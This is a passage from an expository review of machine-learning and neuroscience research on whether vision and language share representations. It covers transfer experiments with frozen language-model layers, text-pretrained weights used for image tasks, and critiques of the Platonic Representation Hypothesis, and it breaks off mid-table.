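The monkey and lesion results are compatible because they concern different parts of the response. The monkey results show that a brain without language can develop most of the arrangement that captions predict. The patient results suggest that connections with language areas then change some of what human visual cortex represents. Chen and colleagues' method was designed to find this remaining part, since it measured only what CLIP explained beyond the other two networks.

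A person might, for example, learn to tell fruit from animals by looking at them, much as a monkey does. Language areas could later strengthen the link between a grey banana and the colour yellow, or draw attention to how two people in a scene are related. Language would then have a real but fairly small effect on an organisation that comes mostly from visual experience.

The studies could also give different results because of timing. Signals from language areas would probably reach visual cortex after the first wave of activity from the eyes. The monkey recordings covered mainly this first wave, while fMRI also includes later activity. Some of that later activity in humans could be feedback that monkeys have too, so the comparison between species may exaggerate the effect of language.

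Applying Chen and colleagues' analysis to the monkeys would be a better test. If CLIP also predicted responses in monkey visual cortex that image-only networks trained on the same pictures could not, its advantage would not be evidence that language changes vision. The case for an effect of language would be much stronger if the advantage appeared only in humans, and mainly in the later part of the response.

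## Text-trained network layers applied to images

In the brain experiments, researchers could compare a region's responses to images and language, but could not retrain the region on something new. In an artificial network, researchers can test for transfer by freezing most of a text-trained model and training the few remaining parts on images. As in other transfer tests, those newly trained parts may account for much of the network's performance on images.

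### A frozen language model as an image classifier

Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021), in *Pretrained Transformers As Universal Computation Engines*, ran this test on GPT-2, a language model with 12 layers and 124 million weights. They froze the attention and feed-forward steps in every layer and trained only four small parts:

- a new input layer, which turns image patches into tokens
- a new output layer, which turns the last token's final vector into a score for each category
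- the vectors that mark each token's position
- the settings of layer normalisation, a step that rescales the tokens' vectors within each layer.

One test used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, such as cats and ships. The parts trained for this test came to about 107,000 weights, or 0.086% of the network, and none of them moves information between tokens. Each photograph is split into 64 patches, with one token per patch. If recognising a cat depends on seeing an ear in one patch above an eye in another, only the attention learned from text can combine the two patches. The new normalisation settings can still change what this attention responds to, because they rescale its inputs.

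The frozen network classified 72.1% of the photographs correctly, compared with 70.3% for a transformer trained entirely on the photographs. It also came close to or beat fully trained transformers at recognizing handwritten digits, calculating with nested lists and classifying proteins by fold. Lu and colleagues suggested that training on language may produce attention layers suited to "universal computation", or supporting predictions in very different modalities.

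The comparison on CIFAR-10 was uneven because the networks differed in depth. The frozen network that scored 72.1% was a 36-layer version of GPT-2, while the fully trained transformer had only three layers because larger ones were hard to train on so few images. With 12 layers, the frozen network scored 68.2%.

Lu and colleagues also froze transformers that had not been trained on text. One with random weights scored 61.7% on CIFAR-10, so most of the text-trained network's accuracy did not depend on learning from language. Another, trained only to remember strings of zeros and ones, scored 62.6% on CIFAR-10. On handwritten digits it reached 97.8%, compared with 98.0% for the text-trained network, so training on these strings seemed to be about as useful for recognising digits as training on text.

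### The learning rate

The *learning rate* sets the size of the steps in which training adjusts a network's weights. Training becomes unstable if the steps are too large, and the network may learn too little in the time available if they are too small. The best rate depends on the network and on how much of it is trainable, so using a single rate can favour one side of a comparison. Lu and colleagues used a rate of 0.001 for every task but one.

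Rothermel, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug*, repeated four of the tasks with learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.01. They trained each network three times at each rate and used a separate set of examples to choose the best one. They also fixed the list task. The original code had cut off long sequences and left out the closing brackets, which made many problems impossible to solve. All the networks in this table have 12 layers, and the figures are percentages of correct answers.

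| Network | Nested lists | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, one pixel per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights, frozen | 38.9 | 98.0 | 61.8 | 44.2 |
| Text-trained weights, frozen | 46.1 | 98.5 | 66.3 | 54.7 |
| Random weights, then fully trained | 57.6 | 98.7 | 77.8 | 62.0 |
| Text-trained weights, then fully trained | 56.3 | 99.0 | 77.7 | 67.8 |

The fully trained networks beat the frozen ones on every task. The original learning rate of 0.001 was just below the point where the fully trained networks' accuracy collapsed. On the version of CIFAR-10 with one pixel per token, any lower rate that Rothermel and colleagues tried would have reversed the original result.

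The claim that frozen text-trained layers work as well as layers trained on images was therefore wrong, but two smaller findings held up. Text-trained weights were a better starting point than random ones for two of the four tasks, if the whole network was then trained on the new data. Among the frozen networks, the text-trained one did better than the random one on every task, though its advantage on handwritten digits was tiny. Tuning the learning rate had raised the random network's score on digits from 91.7% to 98.0%, which removed most of the gap that Lu and colleagues had found.

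When one frozen network processes both text and images, the two uses clearly share parts, but it is less certain how much function they share. The frozen text-trained network had its largest advantage, 10.5 points, when each photograph was fed in as a sequence of 1,024 single pixels. A language model must carry information between distant words, for example from a subject to its verb, and perhaps the same ability helps it link distant pixels. This would be a shared function, though a very general one. Training on other long sequences might teach this ability equally well, but Rothermel and colleagues did not repeat the comparison with networks trained on strings of digits or on images.

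### One language layer in an image network

Pang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Frozen Transformers in Language Models Are Effective Visual Encoder Layers*, added a single frozen layer from the language model LLaMA-7B to an ordinary image transformer, just before the final classifier. A trainable linear layer on each side converted between the two networks' vector sizes. They also removed LLaMA's position information and the mask that stops each word from drawing on later words, since all the patches of an image arrive at once.

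They trained the image network from scratch with the LLaMA layer in place and tested it on ImageNet.

| Network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Image network alone | 80.1% |
| With a frozen LLaMA layer | 80.7% |
| With the two linear layers but no LLaMA layer | 80.4% |
| With a LLaMA layer that also trained on the images | 78.9% |
| With a layer of the same size that started from random weights and trained on the images | 76.9% |

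The linear layers account for half of the improvement, because a control network with the same number of trainable weights gained 0.3 points without any help from LLaMA. Only the remaining 0.3 points can be due to the frozen layer. ImageNet's test set has 50,000 images, so this is a difference of about 150 images. The standard error of a single accuracy score near 80% is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times0.2}{50{,}000}}\approx 0.0018$$

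or about 0.18 points. Both networks classified the same images, which makes the difference between them somewhat more precise than this figure suggests. But two runs of the same network from different random starts would also differ a little, and Pang and colleagues do not report repeated runs for this comparison. By itself, a margin of 0.3 points is very weak evidence that vision can use operations learned from text.

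Results on other tasks make a small benefit more believable. The frozen layer improved accuracy by about one point in both a smaller and a larger image network, and by a similar amount for recognising actions in videos. It also helped slightly with classifying three-dimensional shapes in most tests and with predicting the paths of road users. The extra linear layers mostly worsened results on those last two tasks.

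Whether freezing the layer is better than training it is less clear. After 300 passes through the training images, the version with a trained LLaMA layer fitted those images more closely than the frozen version but did worse on new ones, a sign of overfitting. After only 100 passes, the trained version did better, scoring 76.8% to the frozen version's 75.8%. As with the learning rate in the earlier experiments, the result depended on an arbitrary training choice.

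The controls also leave out a frozen layer with random weights, so they cannot show whether the benefit comes from text or from passing the image through any fixed non-linear transformation. The last two rows of the table are more informative because they compare two networks with the same design and number of trainable weights, which differ only in whether the added layer started from text-trained or random weights. The network with the text-trained start did two points better. This effect is larger than the one Pang and colleagues emphasise, and it agrees with the earlier finding that held up, that text-trained weights can be a useful place to start.

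The layer worked best at the end of the image network. In the shorter training runs, adding it there raised accuracy from 75.3% to 75.8%, but adding it at the beginning lowered accuracy to 72.7%. This fits the expectation that vision and language have little in common in their early stages, when vision is still detecting edges and shapes.

The size of the language model also seemed to matter. Layers from the larger models in the OPT family helped, while layers from the two smallest reduced accuracy to under 72%. However, training with the small models' layers failed at the usual learning rate, so the researchers lowered it, and that change may explain some of the drop.

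### The information filtering hypothesis

Pang and colleagues propose that the LLaMA layer acts as a filter. In a photograph of a cat on a sofa, it would pick out the tokens that cover the cat and increase their influence on the answer.

To test this, the researchers measured how far each token's vector was from the average vector for the image. In networks with a LLaMA layer, the tokens farthest from the average matched the object's outline better than in networks without one. They confirmed this with images in which people had marked the objects by hand. The attention weights were mostly scattered across the image, so better attention could not easily explain the improvement.

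There is a gap between this observation and the network's answer. The classifier does not use the patches' final vectors. It uses only the vector of an extra token, the *class token*, which collects information from the patches through attention. Suppose that $z_v$ is the vector of patch $v$, $w_v$ is its attention weight, and $F$ stands for the processing that follows. In slightly simplified form, the network computes the left side of this expression, while the hypothesis relies on the right:

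$$F\Big(\sum_v w_v z_v\Big)\quad\text{versus}\quad \sum_v w_v F(z_v)$$

The right side applies $F$ to each patch before adding them up, so a patch that $F$ amplifies counts for more in the total than it does on the left, where the patches are merged first. The two sides are equal if $F$ is linear, as Pang and colleagues note, but a transformer's feed-forward step is non-linear. For example, if $F$ squares its input and two patches with values of 1 and 3 each have a weight of 0.5, the left side is 2² = 4 and the right side is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 9 = 5.

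A more serious problem is that the sharper focus on objects was already present in the output of the first linear layer, before the tokens reached the LLaMA layer. The whole image network had trained with the LLaMA layer in place and may have learned to do the selecting itself. In that case, the frozen layer would help mainly by affecting training. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that their hypothesis does not explain how the image features come to work with the language layer during training.

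Even if the hypothesis is right, it is weak evidence that the layer does the same thing with language, because any good image classifier has to give more weight to the cat than to the sofa. To show a shared function, researchers would also need to test whether the same layer selects informative words in sentences in a similar way.

### Starting from text-trained weights

More recent work uses language-trained weights as a starting point instead of freezing them. In *Language-Pretraining-Induced Bias*, Luo and Shen (2026) gave language models a new input layer for image patches, then trained all the models' weights on images. They compared each model with one of the same architecture that started from random weights.

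| Network and starting weights | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, random | 86.0% | 58.0% | 66.5% |
| GPT-2, text-trained | 87.1% | 60.4% | 68.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, random | 79.7% | 49.3% | 64.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, text-trained | 89.4% | 64.7% | 67.7% |

Text-trained weights helped in every case. Llama gained 15.4 points on CIFAR-100, far more than any network in the earlier studies, but partly because Llama did so badly when it started from random weights. It then scored 8.7 points less than the smaller GPT-2 did from a random start, even though it correctly labelled 99.7% of its training images. It had evidently memorised those images without learning enough that applied to new ones. GPT-2 gained only 2.4 points on CIFAR-100 from text-trained weights.

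The benefit extended beyond naming images to locating objects in them. When Luo and Shen initialized the transformer part of a detection network with GPT-2's weights, the network's score on a standard test rose from 36.2 to 38.3.

### Easier training or shared meaning

Text-trained weights might help because language models learn facts about the world that also apply to images, such as that cats are more like dogs than like lorries. Alternatively, the weights might be easier to train on any task.

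Luo and Shen trained GPT-2 to classify CIFAR-10 images after giving every image a random label, so that one cat might be a "ship" and the next a "frog". Knowledge about the world is useless here because the labels can only be memorised. The network learned 34.2% of them when it started from random weights and 93.9% when it started from text-trained weights. Text-trained weights must therefore have some advantage that does not depend on meaning shared between text and images.

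The size of the difference is probably misleading. The network that started from random weights learned 65.9% of the random labels on CIFAR-100, where there is more to memorise because each image has 100 possible labels instead of ten. It should therefore have had enough capacity for CIFAR-10, and its 34.2% looks like a failure of training. Luo and Shen's standard learning rate was 0.001, which had put fully trained networks at a disadvantage in Lu and colleagues' experiments. Luo and Shen didn't try other rates for this comparison, though they did when testing the effect of an additional round of training on random labels. With the much larger Qwen3-8B, the gap on CIFAR-10 was smaller, at 88.2% versus 95.9%.

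Luo and Shen also examined the *loss landscape*, or how the network's error changes as its weights change. It curved much more steeply around the text-trained network than around the other network, but only in a few directions. A larger share of the measured directions also curved downwards (65% versus 35%), which they suggest makes it easier for training to escape from poor solutions. This fits the idea of easier optimisation, but measurements from one pair of networks cannot show that the curvature caused the improvement.

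A comparison with another kind of data is the most useful evidence here. Chronos-T5 is a transformer trained on *time series*, which are sequences of measurements such as temperatures or sales figures. It has presumably learned nothing about cats or ships. But when both networks trained on images with their true labels, it did about as well as GPT-2:

| Starting weights | 100 ImageNet categories | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 |
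|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, trained on text | 76.2% | 60.4% | 87.1% |
| Chronos-T5, trained on time series | 79.7% | 58.1% | 88.2% |

Text was clearly better preparation than time series only for memorising random labels, though Luo and Shen draw the broader conclusion that text is better. On new images with true labels, Chronos-T5, which was trained on time series, did better in two of the three tests. The networks also differ in design, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training data. Still, if time series prepare a network for images about as well as text does, most of the benefit of training on text probably does not come from learning word meanings.

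Easier optimisation doesn't fully explain the benefit of text training either, at least if it only means fitting the training data. With true labels, Llama fitted almost all of its CIFAR-100 training images from either starting point (99.7% and 99.8%), but it did better on new images when it started from the text-trained weights. Training on text may teach general ways of combining tokens that also suit images, or it may just leave the weights with more suitable sizes. Shuffling the text-trained weights within each matrix would help separate these explanations, because it would preserve the weights' sizes but destroy any learned structure.

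Another of Luo and Shen's experiments suggests that the structure matters. They trained only the first five of GPT-2's 24 layers on CIFAR-10 and kept the other 19 frozen with their text-trained weights. The network scored 85.5%, close to the 86.0% of a network with every layer trained from random weights. The later layers of a language model can therefore process image features reasonably well without being trained on images. Like Pang and colleagues' study, though, the experiment needs a control with random weights in the frozen layers.

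### When meaning helps

Gupta, Sundaram and colleagues (2025), in *Better Together*, attribute more of the benefit of text training to meaning. They built an image classifier from the layers of BERT, a text network, and trained it on ImageNet. In one version, they froze BERT's layers and trained only the parts that handle input and output. In another, they froze the layers for the first 2,000 steps, then trained everything. Both versions did better than networks that did not start from BERT's weights.

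Gupta and colleagues attribute this to BERT's semantic knowledge. But their comparison has the same limitation as Luo and Shen's, because text-trained weights differ from random ones in many ways besides encoding word meanings.

A different experiment in the same paper is better evidence that the meaning of the text matters. The researchers trained one classifier on both photographs and sentences about the same categories, without matching any photograph to a particular sentence. Average accuracy on nine sets of photographs rose from 81.5% to 84.0%, and accuracy in identifying car models rose from 79.5% to 86.4%. Text about unrelated subjects did not improve accuracy.

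The two experiments differ in how they connect words and images. In one, a photograph of a Pomeranian and a sentence about Pomeranians carry the same label, so the classifier can use the sentence to learn what distinguishes the breed. In the other, a language model receives image patches for the first time. It may contain plenty of information about Pomeranians, but it starts with no link between the word and the patches that show one. Any benefit at the start of training must therefore come from something more general, although the network might later connect the images to what it learned from text.

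### When text-trained weights do not help

Fang, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Let ViT Speak*, found the opposite on a larger scale. They trained image networks to predict the words of captions, using the design of a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B. One network started from the language model's weights and another from random weights. Each trained on a billion image-caption examples. They then froze these networks and attached each to another language model, which answered questions about images and described them.

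The network that started from random weights averaged 56.0 across 14 tests, compared with 54.8 for the other network. The gap was largest for reading text in images, with scores of 36.0 and 29.5 on one such test. The two networks were about equal on general questions about pictures.

Fang and colleagues suggest that the language model's weights encouraged "language-side shortcuts". A caption that begins "a man riding a" will probably continue with "horse", "bike" or "wave". A network already trained on English text can often predict the next word from the earlier ones, so using the image improves its predictions less. One that starts from random weights has to learn about the images and the language together. This explanation seems plausible, and it would apply much less to Luo and Shen's networks, which produced a category instead of a caption.

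The amount of training data may also matter. CIFAR-100 has only 50,000 training images, too few for a large network to learn from scratch without overfitting, so a good starting point helps. With a billion captioned images, the network can learn most of what it needs from the images themselves. Llama's gain was also smaller on ImageNet, which has over a million training images, than on CIFAR-100, but GPT-2's gains do not follow this pattern.

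Fang and colleagues used the same training settings for both networks. A learning rate that works well for random weights may be too high for weights that already encode something useful, so this result could also depend on tuning. The 1.2-point difference is small enough that a lower learning rate for the text-trained network might remove it.

### Different texts for reasoning and perception

The studies above treat text as a single kind of training data. In *Learning to See Before Seeing*, Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) asked which kinds of text prepare a language model for vision. They ran over 100 controlled experiments, using 500,000 hours of processor time.

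The researchers trained language models from scratch on chosen mixtures of text. They then connected each one to an existing image encoder through an adapter, trained the adapter on a million captioned images, and fine-tuned the combined model on 3.5 million instruction examples, just over half of which included images. They tested each combined model on 16 sets of questions about images. Because every model had the same visual training, differences in the scores could show what each kind of text had contributed.

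In one set of experiments, researchers trained 16 language models of the same size, each on a single source such as code, law or web pages. Some of the best models on spatial questions, counting and visual puzzles had learned from code, mathematics or academic writing, which contain a lot of step-by-step reasoning. Others had learned from writing about art or food, which often describes how things look.

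A small share of text about the visual world in the training data was important, but adding more soon stopped helping. Adding text with a lot of reasoning kept improving visual reasoning over a much wider range. Perception, such as recognising what an image contains, benefited more from broad and varied text. It also depended more than reasoning did on the image encoder and the visual examples used in fine-tuning.

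Han and colleagues conclude that text gives a model separate "priors" for perception and reasoning, abilities that make later visual training easier. Reasoning is a good candidate for a function shared by vision and language. Once the encoder has turned a picture of three cups and five plates into tokens, deciding which group is larger may need much the same operation as comparing the numbers in a sentence. Code and mathematics could train a model in such operations without teaching it what cups and plates look like.

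The experiments measured only the models' answers, so they cannot show that a model uses the same internal steps for pictures and sentences. Nikankin and colleagues found that models mostly use different parts for the picture and text versions of a task, which is a reason to doubt that the steps are the same. Models can also answer some visual questions without using the image. Han and colleagues tested this with a form of visual training that leaves out the images, and they describe how models can use it to "hack" visual tasks with language. A model that has learned to reason from text should be especially good at such guesses, so some of its advantage on visual questions may not involve vision.

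Han and colleagues also see their results as support for the idea that vision and language models come to represent the world in similar ways. But a model can get better at reasoning about an encoder's output even if the two organize concepts differently.

### Frozen language models and visual puzzles

Abstract puzzles show reasoning more clearly because they depend less on knowledge about the world. In *ACRE*, a set of such puzzles, some objects turn on a light when present. Suppose the light is on with a brown cube, off with a yellow sphere, and on with a brown cube and a blue cylinder together. Would the cylinder alone turn it on? The correct answer is that it is impossible to tell, because the cube already explains why the light was on.

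Yun, Sun and Pavlick (2025), in *What is an "Abstract Reasoner"?*, gave these puzzles to LLaMA2-7B, a language model with seven billion weights. They first described the scenes in words, and without further training the model answered 26.4% correctly, below the 33.3% expected from guessing among three answers. They then froze the language model and trained a small image encoder to supply its input.

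| Input to the frozen language model | Correct answers on ACRE |
|---|---|
| Written descriptions, with no training | 26.4% |
| Whole images, through a trained encoder | 75.8% |
| Separate pictures of each object, through a trained encoder | 95.5% |

When Yun and colleagues trained only the vectors that represent the model's words, it also solved a written version of ACRE almost perfectly, so its success with images doesn't mean that it reasons better about pictures than about words. The large improvement came from adapting the input to the task, whether the input was text or images. The drop from 95.5% to 75.8% with whole images suggests that finding the objects was a large part of the difficulty.

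The frozen layers seem to contribute to the reasoning. The encoder processes each scene separately, so it cannot work out that the cube appeared in both scenes where the light was on. The language model's frozen attention has to combine the information from the scenes. This is stronger evidence of a shared function than a small gain in image classification, because the task depends on comparing several scenes. But it does not show that the model learned to make these comparisons from text. Lu and colleagues found that a frozen transformer with random weights could learn to compare two short strings of digits perfectly once they trained its input and output layers. The ACRE puzzles are harder, and testing a frozen random network on them would show how much the language training contributes.

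Results on a second set of puzzles, *MEWL*, were more mixed. Each puzzle shows several scenes with invented words, and the model has to work out what the words mean and then choose the right description of a new scene from five options. With separate pictures of the objects, the frozen model scored 100% on words for colours and 99.5% on words for numbers. On words for spatial relations it scored only 17.3%, slightly below the 20% expected from guessing. It also failed when the right answer depended on what a speaker would find worth mentioning.

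Yun and colleagues also tested what the trained input layer had learned. They used written versions of visual pattern puzzles, in which a grid of shapes has one part missing. After they trained the input layer on simple puzzles, the model needed only 80 examples of a harder kind to compete with one trained on all 8,000. Most of this advantage came from becoming familiar with the puzzles' symbols, rather than from learning something general about how to solve them. When the researchers shuffled the answers to the simple puzzles, leaving no logic to learn, the advantage was nearly as large.

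## How similarly separate vision and language models arrange the same content

The transfer experiments all trained something new to connect a language model to images, so they are weak evidence about how alike vision and language models are before anyone connects them. A more direct test for a shared representation compares two finished models, one trained only on images and the other only on text. Researchers give photographs to the first and captions of the same photographs to the second, then check whether photographs that lie close together in the first model have captions that lie close together in the second.

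### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks that differ in modality, data and training objective are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces". The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of things on a wall. Here the shadows are photographs and captions, and better models supposedly capture more of the events behind them. The hypothesis therefore predicts that alignment between vision and language models will rise as the models become larger and more capable, even if it is still low today.

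The paper gives three reasons to expect models' representations to converge. Fewer representations suit a model that has to do many tasks, a larger model is more likely to find the best representation, and training tends to favour simple solutions. These reasons don't identify the representation that models would converge on, so the paper adds a mathematical argument about an idealised world.

This world is a sequence of separate events. Every event produces exactly one image and one caption, and no two events produce the same image or caption. One learner receives pairs of images. Some pairs come from events close together in time and others from random moments, and the learner has to tell the two kinds apart. It gives each image $x$ a vector $f(x)$ and uses the dot product of two vectors as its score for "close together". With enough data and successful training, the scores approach

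$$f(x_a)\cdot f(x_b)=\log\frac{P(x_a,x_b)}{P(x_a)\,P(x_b)}+c$$

where $P(x_a,x_b)$ is the probability that the two images occur close together and $c$ is a constant. The logarithm is called the *pointwise mutual information*, and it measures how much more often two things occur together than they would by chance. Suppose a boat appears 2% of the time and a lighthouse 1% of the time. By chance they would coincide 0.02% of the time. If they actually coincide 0.2% of the time, the ratio is 10 and its natural logarithm is about 2.3.

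A second learner does the same with captions. Each caption belongs to one event, so captions about boats and lighthouses occur together exactly as often as the corresponding images. Both learners therefore approach the same table of dot products, apart from the constant. The constant cancels when dot products are converted to distances, so the two learners end up with identical distances between items.

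The argument assumes that events are discrete, that the vectors can reproduce the whole table of values, and that both learners learn from which things occur together. Most importantly, it assumes that images and captions match one to one, with no information lost. But real captions leave out most of what a photograph contains, and one caption can fit many photographs. Huh and colleagues raise this problem themselves, noting that no picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". They suggest that when one input contains less information than the other, alignment can rise only to a certain limit.

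Colours come closer to meeting the assumptions, because a colour word matches a patch of colour fairly well. Huh and colleagues derived one arrangement of colours from how often colours occur together in small photographs, and another from language models. The two arrangements were roughly the same, and both resembled how people perceive colours.

### Counting shared neighbours

For a broader test, they used 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions and a *mutual nearest-neighbour score*. For each item $i$, the researchers find the $k$ images nearest to its image and the $k$ captions nearest to its caption. They count the items that appear in both lists, divide by $k$, and average over all $n$ items:

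$$s=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_k^{\text{image}}(i)\cap N_k^{\text{text}}(i)|}{k}$$

Here is an invented example with five pairs and $k=2$, with the nearest neighbour first in each list.

| Item | Nearest images | Nearest captions | Share in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog on a beach | surfer, boat | dog on a sofa, surfer | 1/2 |
| Surfer on a wave | boat, dog on a beach | boat, dog on a beach | 2/2 |
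| Dog on a sofa | cat, dog on a beach | dog on a beach, cat | 2/2 |
| Cat on a sofa | dog on a sofa, dog on a beach | dog on a sofa, dog on a beach | 2/2 |
| Boat at sea | surfer, dog on a beach | surfer, dog on a beach | 2/2 |

The score is 4.5/5, or 0.9. The score expected by chance is $k/(n-1)$, or 0.5, since each list contains two of the four other items. With $k=1$, only the first name in each list counts. The two dogs then do not match, because each dog's nearest neighbour is something in the same setting in the image model and the other dog in the language model. The score falls to 0.6, with a chance level of 0.25. The same two models can therefore look more or less alike depending on how many neighbours the researcher counts.

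Huh and colleagues used $k=10$ and found that better language models tended to align more with vision models, and that better vision models tended to align more with language models. But the highest scores were only about 0.16, which means that an item's ten nearest images and ten nearest captions had about 1.6 items in common on average, compared with about 0.1 items by chance. The paper leaves open whether 0.16 is strong alignment obscured by noise or weak alignment with large differences still to explain.

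### Chance similarity and calibration

The neighbour score ignores how far apart items are. Other measures use all the distances or similarities between items. A common one, *centred kernel alignment* (CKA), gives a score from 0 to 1. It compares every pair of items, much like the representational similarity analysis used on brain scans.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identified two reasons why larger models can score higher on such measures without being more alike. The first is that their vectors have more dimensions. Two sets of unrelated random vectors should have a CKA of zero, but they score well above it when there are many dimensions and few items. The chance level grows roughly with the ratio of dimensions to items, which went up to 8 in the models tested.

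The second reason is that researchers rarely know which layers to compare, so they try every layer of one model against every layer of the other and report the best match. A model with 24 layers and another with 32 give 768 combinations, and the highest score among them will be fairly high even if the models have nothing in common.

Their remedy, called *calibration*, is to shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to their images, then repeat the entire calculation, including the search for the best pair of layers. Many shuffles show what scores chance can produce. The researchers set a threshold $\tau$ that few shuffled scores exceed, typically 5%, and make it the new zero:

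$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

For example, a raw score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25 becomes 0.15/0.75, or 0.20.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same Wikipedia items as before. It reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, and CKA no longer rose systematically with model size. The correlation between the neighbour score and capability stayed near 0.85. Calibration hardly affects the neighbour score because its chance level depends only on $k$ and the number of items, not on the length of the vectors.

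A version of CKA that responds mainly to short distances also showed no alignment after calibration. The models therefore matched to some extent in which items are neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours are. Based on this, the paper proposes an *Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis*, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods. This is a weaker claim than the Platonic one, because identical distances guarantee identical neighbours, but not the reverse.

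### Searching millions of images

Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is nearly 1% of the collection, so the comparison is not very local. If the collection contains only a few cars, both models will pick them as the neighbours of any other car, because nothing closer is available. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the collection includes closer matches. With many cars to choose from, a vision model might pick one in the same pose while a language model picks a caption that names the same make, so their neighbours would differ even though both choices are sensible.

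They kept the 1,024 Wikipedia items as queries and searched for their neighbours in much larger collections. The vision model was DINOv2, which learned from images without captions or labels, and the language model was OpenLLaMA.

| Items to search | Score, ten neighbours | Score, one neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.135 | 0.058 |
| 15 million | 0.008 | 0.001 |

When $k$ was set to 1% of the collection, the score stayed about the same as the collection grew. But 1% of 15 million items is 150,000 neighbours, so the score reflects agreement about broad categories. With a million items, better language models were more aligned with DINOv2 when $k$ was 1% of the collection, but not when it was 10 neighbours.

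A score of 0.008 is still about 12,000 times the chance level for 15 million items, compared with 14 times for the original score. By that standard, the larger search gives stronger evidence that the models have something in common. Koepke and colleagues reply that two identical representations would give each item the same neighbours at every scale. Pairs of models from the same modality came much closer, scoring between 0.35 and 0.62 in the same large collections. A flaw in the score should have affected all the pairs, so the drop for images and text reflects a real difference in fine detail.

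They also reinterpret Gröger and colleagues' result. They argue that comparing ten nearest neighbours among about a thousand items measures broad categories, so the "local" agreement that survived calibration and the "global" agreement that vanished both measure the same coarse overlap. This is a persuasive objection to the word "local", but it doesn't explain why two measures of the same overlap would respond so differently to calibration.

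Koepke and colleagues examined what the overlap consists of, using photographs from ImageNet with machine-written captions of up to 500 words. The best vision-language pairs reached 83–92% of the agreement between two vision models on CKA, which mostly reflects the broadest differences among items, but only 51–58% on representational similarity analysis, which compares the full ranking of similarities. Vision and language representations correlated at 0.75 when reduced to their three main dimensions and at 0.55 with all dimensions included. The finer dimensions were similar across models of the same modality, so they were not just noise.

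The paper concludes that vision and language models agree on the broad layout but organise the details differently. Its search of millions of items supports this more clearly than its comparison by category. In that comparison, agreement between vision and language within single categories, such as one breed of dog, was 77–85% of the level for two vision models. Between the averages of whole categories, the figure was about 84%.

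### Captions and newer models

The original trend might also have been specific to older models. Koepke and colleagues repeated the test on 55 language models, including recent ones, with the original 1,024 items. The newer models kept improving on tests of reasoning and general knowledge, but their alignment with DINOv2 levelled off. A line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' alignment less accurately than guessing their average. The trend partly continued on two tests closer to next-word prediction.

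The levelling off may be due more to the captions than to the models. Wikipedia captions are short and often describe things that the picture doesn't show. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, compared 21 language models, old and new, with DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. They measured the language models' capability with MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

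| Captions | Correlation between capability and alignment |
|---|---|
| Short, machine-written (CC3M) | 0.26 |
| Short, from Wikipedia (WIT) | 0.46 |
| Long and detailed, written by people (DOCCI) | 0.66 |

The difference seems to depend on whether the caption accurately describes what is visible, not on length alone. When another language model shortened the detailed captions to about a tenth of their length, the correlation was still 0.59. The correlation was higher for a test of science questions (0.73) but not significant for a test of mathematics. This makes sense if alignment depends on knowledge about the visible world, which is more useful for science questions than for arithmetic.

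With 21 models, the correlation of 0.66 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.3 to 0.85, so the exact ranking of the caption sets is uncertain. The finding is still good evidence against the claim that the trend has stopped. It does not resolve the objection about fine detail, because Herbst and colleagues also looked for ten neighbours among 1,024 items.

With good captions, the best pairs of separate vision and language models scored just above 0.3, while pairs of models from the same modality scored about 0.5. Separate models even scored higher than the two halves of CLIP, which were trained together to give matching vectors to images and their captions. But a more recent joint model scored higher still, so CLIP's score is not the upper limit for models trained on both images and text.

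Alignment was also concentrated in certain layers and dimensions. On the Wikipedia items, it was highest in later layers, where the two modalities should have most in common. It peaked at 0.143, between layer 21 of DINOv3 and layer 30 of the language model Qwen3-8B. About 100 dimensions captured most of the alignment, although the language models' vectors had between 1,536 and 5,120.

Another cause of lower scores is that many images fit one caption and many captions fit one image. Koepke and colleagues used one dataset with 11 generated captions for each image and another with 12 generated images for each caption. As they added more images per caption, an image's nearest neighbours were increasingly other pictures of the same caption, while the caption's neighbours still belonged to different pictures. The score fell even when they counted any item from the right group as a match. A version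 of the score that adjusted neighbourhood size to the density of items stayed stable. They therefore treat the drop as a limit of the standard score, not as evidence that the models disagree.

### Whether global similarity grows with size

*Back into Plato's Cave* questions how local the surviving agreement is, while *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) questions whether the global agreement really vanished. Shi, Han and colleagues arrange measures of similarity in a lattice, which orders them from least to most strict. Two models with identical distances must rank those distances in the same order, and two models with the same ranking must have the same neighbours. Neither implication works in reverse. For example, distances of 1, 2 and 3 in one model and 1, 4 and 9 in another have the same order but different proportions. The Platonic hypothesis, read literally, belongs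 at the top of the lattice, but most of the evidence for it comes from neighbour scores near the bottom.

Their main criticism concerns how the best match over all layers is calibrated. For CKA, chance similarity varies between layers and is highest in layers whose activity spreads over many dimensions. Those layers set the threshold, even when the best real match is in another layer. If the threshold grows faster than the raw score, calibration can reverse a trend. For example, if a small model has a raw score of 0.30 and a threshold of 0.10, and a larger model has 0.36 and 0.20, the calibrated score is 0.22 for the small model and 0.20 for the larger one.

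Shi and colleagues found this effect in three of four families of language models. The figures are correlations between a model's size and its CKA with vision models, where 1 means every larger model is more aligned than every smaller one.

| Family | Before calibration | After calibrating the best match |
|---|---|---|
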